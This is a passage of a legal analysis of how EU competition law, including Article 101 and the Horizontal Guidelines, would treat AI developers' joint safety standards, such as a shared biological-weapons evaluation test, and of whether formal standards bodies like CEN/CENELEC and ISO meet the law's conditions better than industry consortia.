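Discrimination is a clearer warning sign. Under paragraph 473, an agreement that clearly discriminates against any current or potential member could restrict competition. Giving the founders the method a month before everyone else would clearly discriminate. Different treatment can be legitimate if it has a technical reason. For example, the body could test downloadable models without their filters, because users can remove them, but it could not charge the companies that publish such models twice the normal fee.

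An authority or a rival would also have to show how these facts affect customers. If one small developer loses a contract but a dozen others still compete for it, customers may be no worse off. But if the test delays every developer outside the founding group, customers are likely to have less choice and may pay more.

### A safety standard that a newcomer cannot meet

The European Commission's first example in chapter 7 is a safety standard whose specifications shut out a newcomer's equally good product. The Commission considers this standard likely to restrict competition and unlikely to qualify under Article 101(3). It expects the standard to reduce innovation and product variety, and doubts that it would bring greater efficiency gains than a neutral one.

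This comparison with a neutral standard makes the developers' task harder. If their weapons test gave credit only for filters, they would have to show that it was better than a test that also gave credit for removing dangerous biology from the training data, not just better than no test.

The standard in the example also has no "objective justification", though developers may sometimes have one. Suppose the five had evidence that a user could restore the missing knowledge to a downloaded model with a few days of extra training. They could then require the tester to attempt that training before asking the 400 questions, but they could not refuse to test the model.

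In the example, the standards body's own technical committee had recognised the newcomer's product as equivalent. An AI developer may lack that advantage and might have to get such a finding from a public institute.

### What the developers must prove under Article 101(3)

The developers would first need an efficiency gain. Paragraph 475 lists several that are unrelated to catastrophes, including lower transaction costs and easier choice for customers. If a hundred large customers would each have spent €200,000 checking the same model for biological risks, a single test costing €2 million could save up to €18 million. Such a saving is much easier to prove than a lower risk of attack. Paragraph 476 also requires that companies that want to enter the market can get the information they need to apply the standard, so a secret test that outsiders have no practical way to access would probably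 fail this requirement.

Each restriction must also be indispensable to the gain. Under paragraph 482, a standard should generally cover no more than its aim requires, and if only one technical solution makes sense, the drafters should choose it without discrimination. For the weapons test, this favours a pass mark that limits dangerous help over a list of approved safeguards.

Existing legal duties make indispensability harder to prove. In its chapter on sustainability, the European Commission writes that companies do not need a restrictive agreement to meet a duty the law already places on each of them. The EU's AI Act has placed such duties on providers of the most capable models since August 2025. Constantin (2026) lists these duties in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*: documented adversarial testing, assessing and mitigating systemic risk, cybersecurity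 and reporting serious incidents. Developers therefore cannot justify a restriction merely by saying that it makes them evaluate their models.

The developers might still be able to argue that their agreement is indispensable. The Commission accepts that an agreement can be indispensable if it goes substantially further than the law, or if it reaches the law's goal faster or more cheaply where the law leaves companies free to agree on this. The AI Act does not prescribe a trial with 100 volunteers, so the developers could say that their test goes further. They would also have to explain why each company could not run that trial alone.

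Consumers must receive a fair share of the gain. Under paragraph 485, it is relevant whether the body has procedures to protect users and end consumers. The Commission presumes that consumers benefit from standards that make products compatible or help new products compete with existing ones. That presumption could cover a format for provenance records, but probably not the weapons test.

Finally, the agreement must not allow the parties to eliminate competition. Market shares alone normally cannot show whether it does, but paragraph 486 makes an exception for a de facto standard, because competition may disappear if outsiders cannot get effective access to it. The test is easier to meet for a standard that everyone can use. In the sustainability chapter, the Commission accepts an industry-wide agreement if the companies still compete vigorously on at least one important aspect, such as price.

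### Does harm avoided to non-customers count?

A biological attack could kill people who have never used an AI model. Whether their safety counts depends on what "consumers" means in Article 101(3).

On the strict reading, the people harmed by the restriction must themselves receive enough of the benefit. The Court of Justice took this approach in *MasterCard* (C-382/12 P, 2014), which concerned fees that shops ultimately paid on card transactions, and held that benefits to cardholders could not by themselves make up for the harm to shops. The European Commission follows the same principle in the Guidelines, which require the overall effect on consumers in the relevant market to be at least neutral.

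The Commission's older *CECED* decision, published in 2000, supports the generous reading. The Commission allowed manufacturers to stop selling their least efficient washing machines. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase costs, and wrote that these benefits would give consumers a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing. Britain's competition authority now takes a similar view of agreements to fight climate change, counting the benefits to all UK consumers.

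The updated washing machine example in the Guidelines shows how far the Commission has moved. All the producers agree to phase out models that make up about 35% of sales. Buyers who would have chosen one of those models pay on average at least €40 to €70 more for a machine, but they recover the money within one or two years through lower bills, so they gain even before cleaner air is counted. Testing an AI model for weapons risks does not lower its buyers' bills in this way.

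Even the strict reading allows for what the Commission calls "collective benefits". Benefits outside the market can count if the customers substantially overlap with the people who benefit. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. Europeans who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton do not live where the cotton grows, so cleaner water there counts only if they are willing to pay for it.

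Users of general-purpose AI resemble the drivers. Many Europeans use these models directly, and the Commission's definition of consumers also includes indirect customers, such as people whose bank uses one. A pandemic would threaten all of them. But the Commission warns that the overlap between consumers and beneficiaries is less likely to be substantial when benefits are spread across a large section of society. A specialised biology model sold to fifty laboratories would be more like the cotton example, because almost everyone it endangered would be outside the market.

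The Commission wrote these passages for sustainability agreements, and a weapons test may not count as one. But the idea of overlapping groups comes from general case law on Article 101(3), so it should apply to safety too. Given *MasterCard*, courts are more likely to adopt the strict reading. For models with very many users, though, the overlap should bring its result much closer to that of the generous reading.

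### Valuing an unlikely catastrophe

Competition authorities have little experience valuing even ordinary pollution. In 2013 the Dutch competition authority assessed a plan to close five old coal power stations and valued the cleaner air at less than half of the resulting rise in customers' electricity bills. It could rely on measured emissions and established estimates of the damage they cause, but no comparable record exists for biological attacks planned with the help of AI.

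The usual method would be to multiply the damage by the reduction in its probability. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an attack would cost EU residents €500 billion, including a value for lives lost, and a binding weapons test would prevent one attack in five. The other four would involve companies outside the agreement, methods the test did not cover or no AI at all. Testing the 20 models that the five developers release each year costs €40 million. Customers also lose €150 million a year because models arrive later, so their total loss is €190 million a year if the developers pass on the whole cost of testing. Customers make up 60% of EU residents.

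| Yearly chance of an attack without the test | Benefit to all EU residents | Benefit to customers only | Does the benefit exceed €190 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | €100 million | €60 million | No |
| 1 in 400 | €250 million | €150 million | Only on the generous reading |
| 1 in 200 | €500 million | €300 million | Yes |

Since nobody can measure the chance of an attack with this precision, it may be better to calculate how high it would have to be for the agreement to pay off. On the strict reading, it would have to be about 1 in 316 a year, which is €190 million divided by €60 billion (one fifth of €500 billion, times 60%). On the generous reading, it would have to be about 1 in 526. A court could then ask whether the evidence puts the risk clearly above or below that level.

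In *GlaxoSmithKline* (C-501/06 P, 2009), the Court of Justice held that an agreement's advantages must be sufficiently likely. If the advantage is a lower risk, developers have to show that the test probably lowers it, but they do not have to prove that an attack is probable. A fire door, for example, can reduce the risk of death in a building that never burns down. The size of the remaining risk affects how much the advantage is worth.

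Expected value may also understate the benefit. People buy insurance that costs more than their average loss because they want to avoid ruin. The European Commission allows companies to measure what consumers would pay for benefits to others, for instance with surveys, but warns companies against projecting their own preferences onto consumers. Surveys would be unreliable here, since few people can say how much more they would pay to avoid a risk of 1 in 400 than one of 1 in 1,000.

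The agreement must also cover enough of the market to produce the benefit. In one of the Commission's examples, two out of ten manufacturers stop making polluting washing machines, and customers buy them from the other eight instead. An attacker needs only one capable model, so the 20% of the market outside the weapons test could matter much more than the same share would for pollution.

### What evidence would persuade a court?

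The European Commission wants efficiency gains to be "objective, concrete and verifiable". For collective benefits, companies must describe the benefit, show that it is likely, define who receives it, and show both that customers are among the recipients and that their share outweighs the harm to them. The Commission particularly values reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations. It will consider other evidence when there are no figures, but that evidence must show a benefit to customers that is clearly identifiable and more than marginal.

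A developer should therefore offer more evidence than its own forecast of catastrophe. The volunteer trials would be a good start, but biologists would have to explain how much a better plan raises the likelihood of a real attack. A public institute could repeat some of the trials, and the developer could show how many models had been changed because of the test. If every model passed unaltered, the test would have prevented little, though it might still have reassured customers.

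The developer would need separate evidence that weaker measures had not worked. In the Commission's washing machine example, the industry had already tried advertising campaigns, and studies explained why they failed. For AI, the evidence could be a year of voluntary testing in which several developers skipped the test to launch sooner. Studies commissioned only after a competitor sued would carry less weight than studies the developers used when writing the rule.

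### Rules that pursue a public aim

Developers might instead argue that Article 101(1) does not cover a genuine safety rule. In *Wouters* (C-309/99, 2002), the Dutch bar had banned lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the ban limited competition, but found no breach because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law.

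In *Meca-Medina* (C-519/04 P, 2006), the Court extended this reasoning to a private sports body. Two long-distance swimmers had been banned after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone. The Court asked whether the anti-doping rules, including the permitted level of the steroid, were stricter than necessary, and held that the swimmers had not shown this. The weapons test also uses a numerical limit, so whoever set the pass mark should be able to explain why they chose that level.

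The Court's December 2023 judgments on speed skating and football restate the requirements. The rule must pursue a legitimate aim in the public interest, the means must be genuinely necessary, and the restriction must not go further than the aim requires, in particular by eliminating all competition. The Court also held that this line of cases does not exempt restrictions by object, which companies can defend only under Article 101(3).

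It is unclear whether AI developers can rely on *Wouters* even for milder rules. The leading cases concern bodies that regulate a profession or a sport, and companies that agree on when to sell their own products are in a different position. A court may also be reluctant to read *Wouters* broadly, because that would let companies avoid having to prove consumer benefits under Article 101(3).

In *API* (C-184/13, 2014), the Court closely examined the stated road safety aim of Italian rules that barred hauliers from charging less than minimum operating costs. A body made up mostly of industry representatives had set those costs. The Court found no demonstrated link between the minimum costs and safer roads, and noted that limits on working hours would be less restrictive. It also objected that hauliers who charged less had no chance to show that they complied with the safety rules. Developers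 who write a binding weapons test should therefore let a company prove in another way that its model is safe.

### The example standard with a closed committee

In this version, the five developers alone write and adopt the weapons test. The test is voluntary and does not favour any kind of safeguard, and an independent organisation runs it for everyone at the same price. The agreement falls outside the safe harbour only because the committee that writes the test is closed to others.

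A closed committee is not in itself a restriction by object if the developers closed it to work faster rather than to harm anyone. Its likely effects on competition depend on when customers start to demand the test. If they ignore it for a year, the excluded companies lose little and the agreement probably does not breach Article 101(1). If large buyers demand it from the first day, the founders have the same kind of head start as X/Open's members. With 80% of the market and no equivalent test available, they would then probably be restricting competition.

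*Wouters* would not help the developers much, because they could protect the public from biological weapons without excluding every competitor, by letting competitors' vetted representatives see the dangerous material. An Article 101(3) defence fails for the same reason. The test may bring large benefits, but the developers would have to show that an open committee could not have produced it without long delays or some similar inefficiency.

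The closed version is therefore likely to be unlawful once the test becomes commercially important. The developers could fix much of the problem without starting again by publishing drafts, answering objections and awarding no passes until six months after every developer had received the full method. The founders would lose their head start, and an authority would find it much harder to show harm to customers, even though the agreement would still miss the condition on participation.

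### The example standard with a binding rule

Now suppose the committee is open and access is fair, but the five developers adopt the binding version of the test, with its fines, expulsion and ban on release.

| Step | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction by object | Uncertain | The promise withholds products, but has a narrow safety purpose |
| Restriction by effect | Yes | It delays or blocks models that make up 80% of sales |
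| *Wouters* | Probably fails | Milder rules exist, and the developers are regulating their own sales |
| Efficiency gains | Possibly met | Volunteer trials could show that the test lowers the risk |
| Indispensability | Probably fails | The developers have not tried a weaker rule |
| Fair share for consumers | Uncertain | It depends on the size of the risk |
| No elimination of competition | Probably met | Members still compete on price and quality |

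Indispensability is the main obstacle. The developers must explain why customers could not look at published results and decide for themselves. They can reasonably answer that customers do not bear most of the risk and may prefer a faster or cheaper model. The European Commission recognises this kind of market failure, and accepts that an agreement may be necessary at first because a company that moves alone is at a disadvantage. But this argument supports requiring developers to run the test more strongly than it supports banning the sale of models that fail. The argument is also weaker while the Commission can enforce each company's own duties under the AI Act.

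The ban on release, as written, would probably not qualify under Article 101(3). The softer rule, which lets members release a failing model if they publish the result, is much more likely to qualify.

Experience could change the result. Suppose developers published bad results for a year and released the models anyway, and a public institute found that some of those models gave real help to would-be attackers. The five would then have evidence that the milder rule was not enough. They could propose a two-year ban covering only models with a serious result, under which developers could use equivalent tests and appeal quickly to independent experts. The five would still find it hard to prove that the benefits outweighed the harm, but their argument would no longer depend on speculation about what competitors might do.

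### How to find out beforehand

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the American waiver that Anthropic's chief executive wants with the position in Europe, which "has nobody to ask". The Commission cannot suspend Article 101 for a group of companies, so the claim is right if that is what it means, but companies can ask the Commission for its opinion.

The developers have to begin with their own assessment and should record which condition they miss, why they need to miss it, which alternatives they rejected and what evidence they had at the time. If the agreement later ends up in court, this internal record will be more convincing than an explanation their lawyers write afterwards, though it will not bind anyone.

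Under its 2022 notice on informal guidance, the Commission can issue a guidance letter on a novel or unresolved question. The applicant must describe a real plan, because the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions, and a public answer must be useful enough to justify the work. How to value avoiding a biological attack is unresolved, and AI is important enough to the economy to justify an answer, but the Commission can still decline.

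The Commission will in principle not fine an applicant that relied on a letter in good faith, provided the facts were accurate and have not changed. The letter does not bind courts or national authorities, so a rival could still sue. The Commission also publishes its letters, after removing business secrets, and it can use the applicant's information in a later investigation. SAFA would need to be fairly confident of its plan before submitting it to the Commission.

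The Commission issued its first two letters under the notice in July 2025. One concerned port terminal operators that wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment together, and the other carmakers that wanted to negotiate licences for standard-essential patents as a group. The Commission was broadly favourable to both plans, subject to safeguards. Neither letter dealt with keeping a product off the market for safety reasons.

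The Commission can act faster in an emergency. In April 2020 it sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, a manufacturers' association, so that drug makers could coordinate the supply of medicines for hospital patients with Covid-19. That cooperation was meant to increase output, so it was easier to approve than an agreement to delay AI models would be.

Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 offers much stronger protection. It lets the Commission decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires this. National courts and authorities may not contradict such a decision. But companies cannot demand one, because the Commission acts under Article 10 on its own initiative. It appears never to have used the power. The Commission is revising the regulation, partly to keep up with the digital economy, so developers have an opportunity to ask for a more practical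 procedure.

### What the Commission has said about AI safety

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has publicly supported slower AI development, but this is political encouragement and does not protect anyone from Article 101. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 16 September she told the European Parliament that the EU would arrange a discussion with the major laboratories about how public authorities could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". Companies can rely on an EU institution's assurances only if these are precise and unconditional, and she did not name the laboratories, give a date or mention any particular agreement.

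The Commissioner responsible for competition, Teresa Ribera, has been less enthusiastic. Law360 summarises her position in the title *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The European Commission's published extract from her speech at Fordham's annual conference in New York on 17 September is about stopping large technology companies from using their existing dominance to gain power in AI, and contains nothing on safety cooperation. In Berlin in March, she said that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs". She was speaking about competition policy in general, but the remark fits poorly with a private agreement in which AI developers decide how much speed to give up for safety.

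### The American argument over an exemption

A related debate in the United States is whether developers need an antitrust exemption. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing and information sharing could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from cooperating even when the benefits are clear. Supporters of an exemption or waiver want to remove that fear.

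Opponents of a formal exemption think existing law leaves enough room. Miller argues this about safety work between frontier developers in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. In a November survey, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the competition agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another worried that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete. At least one respondent thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

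The agencies may provide some guidance. According to a submission from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, they withdrew their 2000 guidelines and, in February 2026, asked for comments on new advice about cooperation between competitors.

One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey objected to weighing safety against competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). In that case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. European developers can at least argue safety benefits in court under Article 101(3), but they have to prove them.

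## Do formal standards bodies meet the conditions better than industry consortia?

Developers who doubt they could justify a closed or binding test under Article 101(3) could leave the work to a formal standards body, such as ISO or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. These bodies already have procedures for consulting outsiders, and no group of companies can adopt one of their standards alone. But they take years to finish a standard, and frontier developers often release several models in that time.

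### EU competition law favours neither model

Paragraph 450 of the Horizontal Guidelines supports competition between models of standard-setting, so a consortium starts with no legal disadvantage. Formal standards bodies had a small advantage under the 2001 version, which stated that standards from recognised bodies with non-discriminatory, open and transparent procedures "normally" did not restrict competition. The safe harbour paragraphs of 2023 contain no such sentence, so CEN has to meet the same four conditions as SAFA.

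Formal standards bodies are not immune from competition law either. Under paragraph 437, it applies to the European standards bodies that the EU officially recognises (CEN, CENELEC and the telecoms body ETSI) to the extent that they are undertakings or associations of undertakings. The European Commission cites a case about cement in support.

### The cement standard

EMC Development, a Swedish company, had a method for making what it called energetically modified cement. In April 2000 the 19 national standards bodies that then belonged to CEN adopted a European cement standard, EN 197-1, under a mandate from the Commission. Cement that complied could carry the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. EMC complained that makers of ordinary (Portland) cement had formed a cartel and, through CEN and their trade association, Cembureau, had used the standard to keep competitors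 out.

The Commission rejected the complaint in 2005. The General Court dismissed EMC's challenge in 2010 (T-432/05), and the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal the following year (*EMC Development AB v European Commission*, 2011). EMC had not proved that Cembureau and the chairman of CEN's cement committee had worked together to fit the standard to Portland cement. It also had no evidence that the standard had changed the market, which weakened its argument that the standard was binding in practice. The Commission had argued that buyers preferred Portland cement for other reasons.

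This result offers formal standards bodies only limited reassurance. The EU courts asked whether the Commission had made a manifest error in rejecting the complaint, and did not decide for themselves whether the standard restricted competition. The Commission does not have to investigate every complaint it receives. A national court hearing a damages claim would have to examine the evidence itself.

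The General Court also refused to consider some of EMC's best arguments because EMC had raised them too late. The company had said that unregulated ad hoc groups did part of the work and that nobody had invited it to comment. An AI developer left out of an informal drafting group might make the same arguments.

On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law contains no presumption that harmonised standards breach the competition rules, or that a standard is binding because it can influence trade. A developer that opposes a formal AI standard should therefore object during the drafting and keep records of what customers demanded before and after the standard was adopted.

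### When standard-setting is a public power

Competition law does not apply when a standards body exercises public powers. The leading case concerns Eurocontrol, an international organisation for air traffic safety. In 1997 Selex, an Italian maker of air traffic management systems, complained about Eurocontrol's contracts for prototypes. It argued that the contracts' intellectual property terms could give the companies that built the prototypes a monopoly once Eurocontrol had standardised the equipment.

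In *Selex Sistemi Integrati v Commission & Eurocontrol* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that the competition rules did not apply to Eurocontrol's standardisation work, because all of it was connected with the exercise of public powers. A lower court had separated the adoption of standards, which it considered a public task, from their preparation. The Court of Justice rejected that distinction because the states that signed the convention on air safety had entrusted Eurocontrol with both tasks, and both contributed directly to its public mission.

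SAFA could not rely on *Selex* merely by showing that it also works on safety, because its powers would come from its members, whereas Eurocontrol's came from a treaty between states. *Selex* would probably cover an AI agency that governments set up by treaty and told to write the weapons test.

A request from the Commission, by contrast, does not seem to be enough. CEN wrote the cement standard under a Commission mandate, and the Commission still assessed it under its guidelines on agreements between competitors.

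### How the formal AI committees work

CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, which first met in June 2021. Companies take part through their own country. The developer in Lisbon would join a committee of Portugal's national standards body, typically for a fee, and that committee could appoint one of its engineers to a JTC 21 working group. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, describe six steps:

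1. The Commission requests a standard and sets a delivery date. CEN and CENELEC can also start work on their own initiative.
2. Experts write a draft and try to agree on it unanimously. If they can't, consensus is enough.
3. National standards bodies collect comments on the complete draft from people and companies in their countries. This step is called the enquiry, and very negative comments can lead to a rewrite and a second enquiry.
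4. The national bodies vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for sale.
6. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the law, and can then cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

Among standards, only harmonised ones that the Commission has cited in this way carry a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The experts are volunteers, paid by their employers rather than by CEN and CENELEC. A code of conduct requires them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even against their employers' preferences. It is hard to see how anyone could check whether they do.

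Consensus can also weaken a standard. Pouget and colleagues note that a working group may leave out material that has proved too controversial. If the experts could not agree on a pass mark for the weapons test, for example, they could publish the method without one. Each developer would then decide what counted as a pass, and the test would lose much of its purpose.

The international counterpart is SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint technical committee on information technology that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each participating country has one vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. American and Chinese companies both take part through their national bodies, so SC 42 does not have to decide whether to admit Chinese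 developers, as SAFA would.

SC 42 published its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work, so a company could comply fully and still release a model that would fail the weapons test. SC 42's work also affects Europe, because CEN and CENELEC usually try to build on international standards.

Formal standards bodies differ from one another. ETSI, for example, lets companies join directly and vote. In 2022 the EU amended its standardisation law so that only national standards bodies take the main decisions within the European standardisation organisations on standards the Commission has requested.

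### The EU's own criteria for a good consortium

That law, Regulation 1025/2012, also lets consortia gain official recognition for individual specifications. The Commission can identify a consortium's information technology specification as suitable for reference in public procurement, mainly so that different systems can work together. Its choices include IPv6, the current version of the internet's addressing system, developed by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a private standards body.

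Annex II of the regulation requires the specification to come from a non-profit membership organisation whose process meets three criteria:

- **Openness.** All interested parties in the affected markets can take part in decisions.
- **Consensus.** No important group maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, and the process does not favour any particular stakeholder. Unanimity is not necessary.
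- **Transparency.** The organisation keeps records of its technical discussions, announces new work widely, seeks a balance of stakeholders, and considers and answers their comments.

The specification must also have gained acceptance in the market, be available on reasonable terms, and come with patent licences on FRAND terms.

These criteria are in some ways stricter than the safe harbour. They open participation to all interested parties, while paragraph 452 of the Guidelines gives a right to participate only to competitors. They also require consensus, which the safe harbour does not. If the five developers outvoted every open-weight developer on the pass mark under fair voting rules, the vote could satisfy the safe harbour, but it would hardly be a consensus under Annex II.

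Meeting Annex II does not guarantee meeting the safe harbour, because the annex does not separately require that companies stay free to ignore the specification. A provenance format is also better suited to identification than a weapons test, which has little to do with making systems work together. SAFA could still use Annex II as a checklist. If it did, a court would find it harder to believe that the founders had designed the process to exclude rivals.

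### JTC 21's missed deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. The standards were due on 30 April 2025, but in August 2024 the chair of the committee writing them expected to finish by the end of 2025. By May 2025, reports on an internal timetable indicated that most of the standards would be finished shortly after 2 August 2026, when many of the high-risk rules were due to take effect. These were expected to cover only some of the legal requirements.

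That same month the Commission was considering a delay to parts of the AI Act, partly because of JTC 21's slow progress, and the EU adopted a delay before the standards were ready. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave final approval to an amending regulation on 29 June 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main high-risk deadline moved by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and another to August 2028. As a result, the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the updated timeline in *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025).

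On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286, a standard from JTC 21. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI systems. The citation came about 41 months after the Commission's request. A developer that releases a major model every nine months would release four in that time.

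Part of the delay was outside the committee's control. The final text of the AI Act only appeared in July 2024, more than a year after the request, and the Commission then had to amend the request to match. Even counting from July 2024, the quality management standard took about 27 months, which is too slow for a test that may need new questions with every generation of models.

The comparison with SAFA is also somewhat artificial, because the Commission's request covers high-risk systems. The Commission has not asked JTC 21 for a weapons test for general-purpose models, though it could later. For now, the most detailed EU document on the safety of frontier models is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which did not come from a standards body.

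The Commission led the drafting of the Code. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed (Torchio and Goodger 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*), and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, less than a year after work began. A large and fairly open process can therefore be quick if somebody has the authority to end the discussion. But whoever has that authority can also listen to some participants more than others. Torchio and Goodger report that working group members complained of a lack of transparency in the final months. They also cite Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, which found that industry had privileged access to the Commission during the drafting.

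### Who sits on the committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. The group campaigns against corporate influence, but its finding is not surprising, because companies have the engineers and the budgets, and the most to lose from a bad standard.

National standards bodies decide whether to adopt a standard, so a majority of seats does not give companies a majority of votes. That majority matters more in the working groups, where the experts choose the wording. For competition law, how the seats are divided among companies matters more than how many they hold in total. A committee made up entirely of companies could meet the safe harbour's first condition if it included small developers and newcomers. A committee could still fail that condition despite having many academics if even one rival could not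 take part.

Pouget and colleagues summarise complaints that well-resourced technology companies dominate the European standardisation process and that its design makes it easy to manipulate. A multinational with offices in ten countries can join ten national committees and make the same comment in each, while a start-up with one office can join only one committee.

The cost of taking part helps explain the imbalance. Suppose an engineer who costs €150,000 a year spends a fifth of her time on the committee, and travel and fees add €10,000. Her employer pays €40,000 a year, which is 0.8% of revenue for a small developer with annual revenue of €5 million. A company with revenue of €10 billion could send ten such engineers for 0.004% of its revenue. The small company has a right to take part, but it may have nobody to send when three working groups meet in the same week.

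Paragraph 452 of the Guidelines is about the standards body's rules, so high costs of taking part do not necessarily put a formal body outside the safe harbour. The body's own fees are easier to challenge than travel costs. EU law already provides some funding for organisations that represent small companies, consumers, workers and the environment, but many stakeholders think this is far too little.

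### The two models against the four conditions

| | Formal standards body | Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted participation | Open through national bodies, but costly to use | Depends on the membership rules; founders often start alone |
| Transparency | Public work programme and enquiry, but confidential working drafts | Ranges from fully public drafts to none |
| No obligation to comply | Normally met | Met unless members bind themselves |
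| Access on FRAND terms | Established patent policies; buyers usually pay for the text | Depends on the policy; often free of charge |
| Speed | Often several years | Can be months |
| Frontier expertise | Depends on volunteers | Strong if leading developers take part |

Formal standards bodies do best on participation. Membership, which SAFA has not yet settled, is barely an issue for them because every competitor with a presence in a member country can join in some way. It is less clear that a company has enough influence when its national delegation votes against its interests. The company can still argue its case in the working group and submit comments during the enquiry, which is more than the outsiders had in X/Open.

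Formal standards bodies do surprisingly badly on transparency. JTC 21's experts are not allowed to reveal the contents of working drafts or ongoing discussions. A company outside the national committees may not see the full text until the enquiry, after the experts have chosen the scope and method. It can learn what is coming from the public work programme, but the dates may not match the committee's confidential plans. This practice may fall short of paragraph 453, which covers every stage of the work. The World Wide Web Consortium publishes its drafts as it works, which is closer to what the Commission describes.

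On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request concerns the organisations that write the AI Act's harmonised standards. It is not a finding under competition law, but it makes JTC 21 harder to present as a model of openness for SAFA to copy.

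Both models can easily meet the third condition. Under the European process, developers can ignore a standard and show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. National standards bodies must withdraw any of their own standards that conflict with a new European one, which does not bind companies but leaves them fewer formal standards to choose from. A consortium cannot force its rivals to withdraw their standards.

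On access, formal standards bodies have long experience with patents. ISO and the IEC ask patent owners to declare whether they will license free of charge or on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and leave out the technology if the owner refuses both. This experience is less useful for 400 secret questions, which another organisation would have to keep and run. CEN and ISO also charge for copies of their standards, which has drawn legal challenges when a standard supports EU law, whereas consortia often publish for free.

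### The case for each model

Supporters of formal standards bodies can concede that small companies struggle to pay for a seat, because even an absent company benefits from a procedure that the largest companies do not control. The five developers could dominate a working group and still lose the vote, because national bodies also hear from regulators, academics and consumer groups. The enquiry lets a company that missed every meeting show that the draft excludes its product. A judge would also already know these procedures and would not have to study the statutes of a new Californian organisation.

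That protection is weaker if few people outside the leading companies understand the subject. A national committee with no expert on pathogens or model evaluation may accept whatever the developers' biologists propose, in which case its vote would add delay but little scrutiny.

The best argument for consortia is that frontier developers know things that nobody else does. They can see how an unreleased model responds to questions about pathogens, and they can change a test within weeks if it measures the wrong thing. Pouget and colleagues doubt that experts could set numerical safety limits across the whole range of high-risk AI, as they do for lead in food. Setting a limit for a single test of a single danger is more promising, but only for people who have run many such tests.

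But those people work for the companies the test is supposed to restrain, and speed would help them establish a test that suits their own models before anyone else could propose a better one.

Research on information technology suggests that this speed depends less on the type of organisation than on what is at stake. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied the IETF, a private body open to anyone. Its standard-setting slowed between 1993 and 2003, which Simcoe linked to conflicts over who would gain as the internet became commercial. SAFA might be quick while three companies with similar interests write the rules, but it could lose part of that advantage if it admitted Cohere, Meta and the open-weight developers, as the first condition requires. The slowdown might be smaller for a biological weapons test, which would have fewer winners and losers than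 a networking standard full of patents.

### A consortium draft in a formal body

Developers can use both models over the life of a standard. A consortium can write a specification and then submit it to a formal standards body, and the joint committee that oversees SC 42 has fast-track procedures for this.

The best-known example of formal standardisation going badly is Microsoft's Office Open XML document format. Microsoft took the format to Ecma International, an industry association, which adopted it in December 2006 and then submitted some 6,000 pages for a fast-track vote at ISO and the IEC. The format failed the first ballot in September 2007, when national bodies sent in thousands of comments. Sweden's national standards body had cancelled its vote in favour because one participant had voted more than once. The format passed in 2008 after changes, and Brazil, India, South Africa and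 Venezuela appealed without success.

The transfer did some good, since outsiders forced changes that Ecma had not made. But the national bodies had five months to review a text on which Microsoft had worked for years, and they could do little about its basic design. In legal terms, a transfer can cure some defects and leave others:

| Problem in the consortium | After transfer to a formal standards body |
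|---|---|
| Outsiders had no vote on the final text | Largely cured, if the body can amend or reject it |
| Nobody published the drafts | Cured for the enquiry and later versions only |
| The consortium had no patent policy | Cured for patents that the new policy covers |
| Founders gained know-how while drafting | Remains until outsiders have had time to catch up |
| Founders keep the secret questions | Remains unless they hand over control |
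| Members agreed to exclude a rival or fix prices | Remains unlawful |

A vote by 30 countries would not undo an earlier agreement to shut out a newcomer. The newcomer could still claim compensation for business it lost before the formal body corrected the text.

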